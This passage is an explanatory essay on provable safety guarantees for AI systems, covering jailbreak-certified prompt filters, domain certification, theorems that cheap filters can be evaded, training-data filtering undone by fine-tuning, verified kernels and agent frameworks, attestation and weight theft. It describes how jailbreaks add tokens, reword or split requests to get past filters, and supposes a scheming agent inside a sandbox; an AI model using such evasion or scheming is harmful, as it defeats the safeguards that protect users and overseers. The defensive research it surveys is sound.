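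Manheim is right about that passage, but Dickson was discussing the DNA screening example, in which Dalrymple and colleagues want the machine to reject any sequence that could contribute to harm. The paper contains both the narrow proposal and this broad one, and defending the narrow one doesn't answer objections to the broad one.

Omohundro goes further and says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that decides by itself which DNA is safe for humans. He says they assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and wanted proof that a rogue AI could not make the machine produce anything else. But their 2023 paper describes a biochemical design AI that "would not synthesize designs unless they were provably safe for humans", which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds understandably read literally.

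The list of permitted sequences is nevertheless a much better proposal than the one the critics attacked. It blocks new pathogens that a list of known ones would miss, and its proof contains no biology because the board makes the biological judgements, though its members can be wrong. Researchers, however, often need sequences that nobody has made before. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, so any list will omit nearly all the harmless ones, and a laboratory with a new idea has to wait for approval. Even a permitted sequence may be dual-use.

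Critics and supporters also disagree about how much certainty anyone promised. Martinez Suñe reminds Dickson that the framework allows a proven limit on the probability of failure. Dickson answers that the results people most want would still require certainty or something close to it, because adversaries look for whatever failures remain. For DNA, he is partly right. A 1% limit per sequence would be useless, but a small enough nonzero limit would be worth having if it held for every sequence an adversary could choose.

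Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the movement as a whole is harder to dismiss. He says supporters talk about closed and well-understood fields when they argue that their approach is feasible, but about rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments. He attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship, but he says the approach is "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. Another commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the paper appeared.

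Ammann claims less for the approach than the critics say her side does. She recommends it for fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. By her account, it might be possible to prove that a synthesis machine won't make a listed virus or that an intruder can't get into a power grid, but we shouldn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never help a poisoner.

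## Guarantees about filters and refusals

Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never help a poisoner, so developers use several imperfect safeguards together. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter each prompt before it reaches the model, and often filter the answer as well.

Refusal training can't guarantee that a language model will refuse every dangerous request. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible token some probability. Training makes dangerous answers much less likely after the kinds of prompt the developers thought of, but not impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls such training "support-preserving" and studies its limits when developers combine it with filters that have limited computing power. A tiny probability of a dangerous answer would do no harm if it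 stayed tiny after every prompt, but nobody has proved an upper limit for all prompts, and jailbreaks are prompts that raise the probability. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that added only 20 tokens to a harmful request and succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5, which had recently been a leading model.

### How often an alarm is right

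Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests to a chatbot is malicious. A filter detects 99% of the malicious requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Filter raises an alarm | 99 | 99,999 |
| Filter lets the request through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only about 1 in 1,000 of the filter's alarms is correct. The filter may still be worth having, because it cuts the number of malicious requests that get through from 100 to 1, and a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than a polite refusal. But a developer who called the police on everyone who set off an alarm would report about 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be correct.

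A second, slower filter could check only the requests that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 1 in 11 of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two filters would probably make mistakes on the same requests.

Someone who keeps rewording a request has a much better chance than 1 in 100 of getting it through. A filter meant to prevent misuse can also be biased. If it misreads a dialect, most of the false alarms could fall on the people who speak that dialect.

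### Certifying a prompt filter

Kumar and colleagues built the first defence against jailbreaks with a provable guarantee. Their method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary filter. Suppose the filter recognises a 15-token request for a poison but misses it when someone adds 20 tokens of nonsense at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on. After 20 deletions only the original request remains, which the filter recognises, so the system blocks the prompt.

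This argument is the whole proof, and it holds for any 20 tokens the poisoner might add. The system therefore detects harmful requests under this kind of attack at least as often as the filter detects unaltered ones. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests, and the system correctly passed 97% of safe ones. A smaller classifier they trained for the purpose caught all 120 harmful requests in its test and passed 98% of the safe ones. Even if real requests resemble those in the test, the classifier's true miss rate could still be about 2.5%, by the rule of three.

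The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 50-token prompt, of which up to 20 tokens may have been added, the system needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end and about 800 if they form one block anywhere. If they can be scattered through the prompt, it needs more than 100 trillion. Even with the smaller classifier and a limit of six scattered tokens, checking a single prompt took 28 seconds.

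More checks also cause more false alarms. For example, deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question that the filter should block.

The certificate covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply if the poisoner rewords his request. Randomized smoothing certificates for language models have a similar limit. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, but their guarantee covers only a bounded number of changes to the prompt. An earlier smoothing certificate assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a set number of its characters change, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) says is rarely true in practice.

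*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) instead tests whether a filter blocks everything in a region of harmful meaning. The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and represented each region as a box in the classifier's internal numbers. In every box they tried, a verifier found a point the classifier would let through. As with the verified sentence classifiers, such a point may not correspond to any real text. A second kind of certificate, based on a probability model of the harmful examples, covered between 55% and 90%, depending on the classifier. The worst of the three reached 100% with a more cautious threshold, but such a threshold also tends to block more harmless text.

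### Keeping an assistant on its subject

A bank's chatbot doesn't need to discuss poisons. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses this narrow scope to obtain a guarantee that holds for every prompt. The system limits which answers the chatbot can give and doesn't try to recognise attacks.

It combines a large general model *L* with a small guide model *G*, which has learned only from text on the permitted subject, such as conversations about accounts and loans. *L* writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that *L* gives this answer to this prompt, *G*(*y*) the probability that the guide would write the same text without seeing any prompt, and *N* the number of tokens in the answer. The system releases the answer only if

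*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

The number *k* sets how strict the test is. If an answer fails, *L* tries again, and after *T* failures the system declines to answer. The theorem is that, for every prompt *x*,

P( the system answers *y* ) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

In a single attempt, *L* proposes *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*). If that probability is above the limit in the test, the system never releases *y*. Otherwise, the probability of releasing *y* is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). Allowing *T* attempts multiplies this by at most *T*. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording can raise it.

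Suppose *k* = 3, with a single attempt and a 20-token answer. If the answer explains how to make a poison, the bank's guide might give each token a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which makes the bound about 10⁻⁴². If the answer is about loans, the guide might give each token a probability of 1 in 8, which makes the bound 1, so it doesn't restrict the answer.

Emde and colleagues measured the cost on medical questions, with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and a guide about 40 times smaller. They chose *k* so that the bound stayed below a given limit for every off-topic answer in a test set. A stricter limit made the system reject more correct medical answers:

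| Limit on the probability of each off-topic answer | Correct answers given on a medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The bound applies to each exact text separately, and the same advice can be written in very many ways. If a million different off-topic answers each had a limit of one in a billion, the chatbot could still go off topic once in a thousand requests. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits for all off-topic answers is intractable, and they check a finite sample instead. The theorem therefore limits the chance of any particular off-topic answer, but not the overall chance that the chatbot goes off topic.

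The method suits narrow assistants because the guide has to assign high probability to permitted answers and low probability to forbidden ones. For example, instructions for growing a virus look nothing like a bank's conversations with its customers. But a general assistant has to discuss chemistry and medicine, and a guide trained on texts about those subjects would assign a fairly high probability to an answer about a toxin, making the bound too loose to be useful.

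Even a narrow assistant can give bad answers on its own subject. Emde and colleagues point out that the guide doesn't take the question as input. "Once a year" is a good answer when someone asks how often to file a tax report, but terrible advice on how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The certificate offers little protection against bias, because unfair advice about a loan is still on topic for an assistant that handles loans.

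### What a cheap filter cannot detect

Prompt filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would make every answer slower and more expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work. The theorem, which also appears in the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), makes four assumptions:

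- The filter does much less computation than the model.
- The filter's developers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's weights.
- Honest users send a great variety of prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security rests on unproven but widely used assumptions.

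Under these assumptions, for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a source of adversarial prompts that makes some model produce harmful answers. No filter of the kind described can tell the two sources apart. The adversary needs no secret arrangement with the model's developer.

The filter has to work for whatever model it is given, so one counterexample is enough to prove the theorem. Ball and colleagues designed a model for this purpose and acknowledge that its behaviour may look contrived. They reply that seemingly contrived flaws have caused real damage before, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal over 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that any particular commercial model has the flaw. The theorem shows that no filter using little computation can be guaranteed to work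 for every model, though one may still work well on a given model.

It is also unclear how much less computation the filter must use than the model for the theorem to apply. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the filter's running time is the model's running time raised to a fixed power below 1. If the power is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter takes a million. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, has about 12 billion parameters, roughly an eightieth as many as Kimi K2. The theorem is about how running times grow, so it doesn't show whether a gap of that size is large enough.

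Stronger versions of the theorem show that an adversary can evade any efficient filter, even one that does more computation than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the adversary through a secret or a published key. Like the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, these results matter mainly when the model's supplier is dishonest.

A companion theorem concerns filters that see both the prompt and the answer. For every model there is a second one, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even if the filter does more computation than the model. Nobody can consult this measure of harm when the answer appears. Ball and colleagues compare it to nature's verdict on what the answer eventually leads to. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography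 to AI* (2026) explains that the theorem has to keep the measure separate from the filter because a computable measure would itself be a filter.

The companion theorem therefore matters more for harms that are hard to recognise than for leaks such as account numbers written as digits. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The harm is bias, which might become visible only after the company has followed the plan for some time.

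Developers still have several options. The prompt theorem doesn't cover a filter that does about as much computation as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a filter would still use the untrusted model. One possible reason is that a system can be good at judging requests without being good at answering them, but the developer would then have to show that the filter is trustworthy. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with access to the model's weights, and Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have such access. A bank can avoid the problem by letting customers choose from 500 fixed questions, because the filter then only has to compare each prompt with a list.

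Even without cryptography, a person can evade a filter that judges one request at a time by splitting a harmful aim into parts that each look harmless.

### Removing the knowledge itself

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't explain it, whatever the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

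To avoid spreading dangerous information, the researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless topics. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on scientific text about the missing topics. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

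This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and running it longer would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. They do not prove that an attacker needs any particular amount of text, and they acknowledge that a cleverer attack might recover more than theirs.

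The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. Extra training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text could read it themselves. However, a novice may need the model to explain it.

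Because such knowledge is often dual-use, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could restore the missing knowledge without training a second model from scratch, but doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary.

Filtering seems much less useful against bias. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A tendency to treat groups differently can come from patterns spread across ordinary text, so there may be no small set of documents to remove.

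More recent work tries to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppress medical knowledge while the model learns everything else. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one that had only been filtered to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. There is less evidence about models that work with biological sequences instead of language. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on those genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use abilities, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have done.

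### When anyone can alter the model

All the certificates for filters assume that the developer runs the system. If the developer publishes the weights, users can leave out the prompt filter or run Emde and colleagues' large model without its guide, and the theorems about the combined system no longer apply. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, sometimes without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one safeguard they had added after the main training, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out.

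Missing knowledge is thus the only one of these protections that remains in a published model, and it lasts only until someone restores the knowledge. The developer can't recall the copies if a new attack appears. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper resistance among the unsolved problems, along with monitoring how people use a model after its release.

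Open models also reduce the value of guarantees for closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models were six to twelve months behind closed models. If that gap held, a perfect filter on the best closed model would keep a dangerous ability from a poisoner for about that long, unless the developers of open models had removed the ability from theirs.

Open weights make it easier to check a model for bias because any auditor can examine it in full, which is the access Ball and colleagues want for governments. But the audit no longer applies if a bank retrains the model before using it on loan applications.

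## Proofs about the software and hardware around the model

The filters on a closed model protect people only as long as nobody steals the weights and runs a copy without the filters. Preventing that theft depends on ordinary software and hardware, such as login systems, operating systems and chips. The same components determine which files an AI agent can open and where it can send money. Engineers designed them to follow written rules, so their properties are much easier to prove than those of a neural network.

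A bank that takes this route tries to prove that, whatever its chatbot outputs, no payment above £100 goes out without a person's approval and that the chatbot cannot open personnel files.

### Treating the model as an unknown

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows that such a proof need not depend on how the model works. An AI agent acts through a framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file or sending an email. Moon and Varshney represent the model to the verifier as an empty procedure that may return any action on the framework's list at any time. They prove that the framework follows its rules for every possible sequence of these actions. The proof holds even if the model is scheming or a customer has tricked it, because the model can still only produce a sequence of actions from the list.

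Suppose the bank's rule is that the chatbot may pay out at most £1,000 a day. The proof has two stages. The first shows that a simplified framework always obeys the rule. This framework keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would push it over £1,000. The total starts each day at zero, and no action can take it past the limit. The second stage shows that every step of the real framework matches a step that the simplified one allows.

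Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents. Language models wrote the specification and the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. An information barrier was meant to stop the models from writing rules that the code would satisfy trivially.

The theorem assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the framework. If the agent can exploit a flaw in the operating system to send an email directly, the proof does not apply. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox, which confines a program to part of a computer. Sandboxes can fail too, and Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw that went unnoticed in Linux for nearly a decade. They say that proofs of this kind cover actions and access, not the content of answers.

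### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may use. A flaw in it can defeat every protection that runs on top of it. A team in Australia developed a small kernel called seL4 and in 2009 finished proving that about 8,700 lines of C code do what the kernel's specification requires, whatever programs run on it. The proof rules out crashes and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a computer.

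The team later proved that seL4 enforces access rights. A program can read or change another program's data only if it holds a permission to do so, which it cannot forge. A bank could put its chatbot in one compartment and its customer records in another, with a verified filter as the only connection. An intruder who took over the chatbot's whole compartment would still have to go through the filter to reach the records.

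The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines written directly in machine instructions, and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. For some processors, the team later proved that the compiled code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. The access proofs do not rule out every timing leak, in which one program learns about another from how long an operation takes.

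Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. The team estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take about six person-years. At the original rate, a proof for a million lines of code would take 2,300 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines.

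The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 and other verified software in an unmanned helicopter. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, DARPA invited expert hackers to break into the flight control system around 2015, and they failed to gain control of it. Their failure is weak evidence of security by itself, but it adds something to the proof because the hackers could also have attacked anything the proof took for granted.

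### What Claude proved in 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to open images or unpack compressed files. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company.

The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on vast numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and then wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property proved is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed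 assertion (a check the programmer put in the code). The proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody needs to read them, because Rocq, a proof checker independent of Claude, confirmed that each proof establishes its specification. The proofs are about the machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler.

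A proof attempt fails if the property is false, and this exposed faults that years of testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, puts the number of hidden faults in the hundreds and describes several:

- A counter that dropped below zero could make a decompression program write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory.
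- One program read outside its permitted memory after a particular sequence of file operations.
- libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get around a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows why proofs find faults that fuzz tests miss, since fuzz tests rarely try inputs that large. Claude also repaired faults and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

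The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in a single file. They assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. Most servers and phones use other processors, so their compiled code is different and the proofs do not cover it directly. Anthropic emphasises that verified software can still contain errors, because each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in it.

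The property is also much weaker than the one proved for seL4. A login program that accepts every password could still have this property, as long as it never crashes.

### Whether the help comes too late

AI already helps substantially with proofs about software, although Dickson predicted that it would not help much with the modelling behind safety proofs until it was superintelligent. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. On an older test that asked only for Dafny proofs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

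At that stage, Claude still needed an expert to direct it. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, reports that Claude could complete many difficult steps alone but needed the author as a "project manager". Much longer proofs followed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, that fills about 17 million lines of Lean.

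These results don't settle Dickson's doubt, which was about models of the physical world. A proof about an image decoder needs only a model of the processor and operating system, and engineers have already written descriptions of both.

Attackers may also find the flaws in a program before anyone has verified it. Anthropic points out that AI can now easily find and exploit the flaws in most software, so every unverified program is becoming easier to attack while researchers are still extending proofs to more programs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups that hope to verify in hours or days what takes experts years by hand. He adds that training AI for this is harder than for mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first specify how each application should behave.

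The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has studied the question specifically for AI companies. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about RAND's study of the same name, the study examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. RAND published it on 4 June 2026, more than four months before Anthropic's result, so it could not take that result into account.

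RAND also funds a practical test. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to use AI to help verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. The code is part of Linux and already widely used. The goal is to prove that it is memory-safe and follows the WireGuard protocol's specification. This would be more informative about AI security than another proof that code doesn't crash, because software that never crashes can still let the wrong person connect.

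*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and detailed permissions for AI agents third. The agenda discloses that one co-author helped found a company that sells oversight tools for agents and could benefit from both recommendations, although the experts' scores determined the ranking.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

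When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the main bottleneck. A specification can look correct and still be too weak. For example, AI agents wrote and verified a compression program called lean-zip in Lean. One theorem about it is that compressing any data below a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection with trivial solutions of this kind.

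Mathematicians have a good safeguard against proving the wrong statement. For Fermat's last theorem, a program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. A bank has no comparable library that specifies who should have access to its customer records.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies the faults that a no-crash proof leaves untouched. These are logic bugs, in which a program runs smoothly but breaks one of the implicit rules about how it should work. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could rediscover 21 known bugs of this type, with and without a statement of the broken rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for the two best methods:

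| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Attempting an informal proof of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Claude found nearly every violation once it was given the rule, so the lack of stated rules seems to have been the larger obstacle. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this, because giving Claude the rule also narrowed where it had to look. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which of its many unwritten rules a program breaks.

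### The unverified code beneath a proof

A verified program still runs on software that is only assumed to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attack on lean-zip. The author removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been verified, then had Claude search for faults over a weekend. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults outside that code.

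The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every program written in Lean. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. The computer stores this sum in 64 bits, which can hold numbers up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 then makes the sum wrap around to 23, like a car's odometer passing 999,999. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads data into them as if the space were almost unlimited, which causes a buffer overflow.

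The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when the author reported it and a repair was pending. It doesn't cast doubt on theorems that mathematicians have checked in Lean, because a separate part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs. The kernel has had bugs too, but as Hindustan Times explains, programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, so they can check a proof with more than one.

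The second fault was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading a ZIP archive's metadata. When the metadata gave a size of several exabytes, the code tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashed.

The verified code withstood the attack, as intended. But an intruder can exploit any available fault, including one in code that the verified part relies on. Verifying the runtime would remove this weakness but leave the operating system and the processor beneath it unverified.

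### Faulty settings

Correct software can still be misconfigured. The seL4 kernel enforces whatever permissions it is given, so if an administrator gives the chatbot access to the personnel files, the kernel will allow that access.

TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports how common such problems are. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 large open-source projects with more than 17,000 settings in total, 3,842 of them relevant to security. The projects accepted 162 combinations of settings whose intended behavior they didn't document, and some of these combinations switched off security controls. In one project, a setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate, and a second setting was supposed to postpone that check. Using both disabled the check without warning, and nobody noticed for 21 years.

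A proof can cover settings if the specification mentions them. Twenty on-off settings give about a million combinations, too many for an administrator to test, but a verifier can often check them together. The bank would have to prove its rule for the configuration it uses, and prove it again whenever an administrator changes a relevant setting.

### Showing which system is running

An auditor who has seen a proof of the bank's software still needs to know that the bank is running that software. Attestation lets a computer provide evidence of this. When a server starts, a small program fixed in the chip calculates a fingerprint of the next program, which is a short number that changes if even one bit of that program changes. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the chatbot. The auditor sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the number and the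 fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the verified software. The random number prevents the bank from replaying an old reply.

The evidence is reliable only if the chip is secure. Help Net Security reports that Claude found a flaw in the update procedure of Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that performs this first check. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware, its lowest layer of software. The bank also has physical access to the server, which is in its own building. In 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 could extract attestation keys from an Intel server processor, which would let anyone holding them sign false fingerprints.

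Many chips combine attestation with encrypted memory, so that even a server's owner should not be able to read the data being processed. This combination, called confidential computing, ranked fourth in *AI Security Priorities*. It could protect a model's weights on rented servers, though a stolen key would undermine it too.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the provider's chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, as banks do in zero-knowledge proofs of fairness. The builders tested the tool on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second, far faster than zkLLM. A request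 of 1,024 tokens therefore takes around nine seconds, and checking the proof takes about 17 seconds.

With FlashProve, each graphics processor still does only about 1/72 as much work as it would without the proofs. A provider could reduce this burden by keeping records of all its replies and proving only those that an auditor picks at random. If it had used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. FlashProve's developers also warn that the protocol they verified in Lean, the description in their paper and the program people run may differ, so someone has to compare them by hand.

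Neither method shows that the identified system is safe. Unless customers insist on evidence with every decision, the methods also won't reveal a second server that the bank hasn't disclosed.

### Chips that refuse unapproved programs

Provably compliant hardware would go further than attestation, which only reports what a chip is running, by blocking any program that breaks the rules. The term comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which a chip runs a program only after checking a proof that it follows the rules. A simpler design would check only for a regulator's signature or a licence that expires unless renewed. Chip designers already formally verify parts of their circuits, so it is conceivable that they could prove a design has no way to bypass such a check.

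The harder problem is writing the rule, because a chip's multiplications and additions look much the same whether they belong to a bank's chatbot or to a model that designs viruses. The rule would therefore have to refer to a list of approved programs, or to proofs about them, and whoever controlled the approvals would have great power over who can use AI.

A proof about the design also doesn't establish that the factory built the chip to that design, or that nobody has since opened it and cut a connection. Dickson's demand for continuous inspection therefore applies here. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth among the things the field should develop. Older chips without such protection would remain in use.

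### Theft, misuse and bias

These proofs are most useful against theft. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a verified device limits all outgoing data to four gigabytes a day, enough for a million replies of four kilobytes each. A thief who took over every server behind the device would need at least 250 days to copy the weights out, and copying them that fast would leave no room for ordinary replies. The guarantee holds however the thief broke in, as long as the device is the only way out. It doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

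They also help against misuse that requires an action the system can block. If the payment software provably refuses a transfer of £50,000, a criminal can't get one by tricking the bank's chatbot into attempting it. But someone allowed to make payments can still make them for a bad purpose, and a thief can stay below the limit. The poisoner who asks about a toxin needs no forbidden access. He logs in correctly and the approved model runs on the approved chip, but the text it gives him helps him do harm.

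Such proofs do very little against bias. The bank could prove that its loan program never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but this is fairness through unawareness again, and the program can still use the postcode as a proxy. Access controls can stop an outsider from tampering with the training data to make the program mark down one group. Attestation or FlashProve can stop the bank from showing an auditor one model and using another. But all of these proofs will still hold if the approved model is itself biased and turns people down unfairly.

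## Safety cases and audits where no proof exists

A developer who cannot prove that a chatbot will never help a poisoner still has to decide whether to release it. Nuclear plant operators have a similar problem, and regulators often ask them for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models make such a case for their systems. Lawmakers have relied more on audits to address bias, measuring how a system treats different groups.

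### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts that people can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. Most cases also contain assumptions, for which nobody offers evidence. If the bank's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a year, its case might look like this:

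- Claim: on average, the chatbot reveals at most one account number a year to the wrong customer.
- Evidence: a proof that the filter blocks every account number written in digits, and 300,000 test conversations in which no number came out in words.
- Argument: a number can leak only in digits or in words. The proof rules out digits, and the tests limit leaks in words to about one a year, with 95% confidence.
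- Assumptions: real conversations resemble the tests, and nobody is trying to extract account numbers.

A safety case can therefore include proofs, but it is only as strong as its weakest step. For a bank's chatbot, the weakest step is the last assumption, because some users are thieves.

The easiest way to argue that a model is safe from misuse is to show that it isn't capable of helping. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder.

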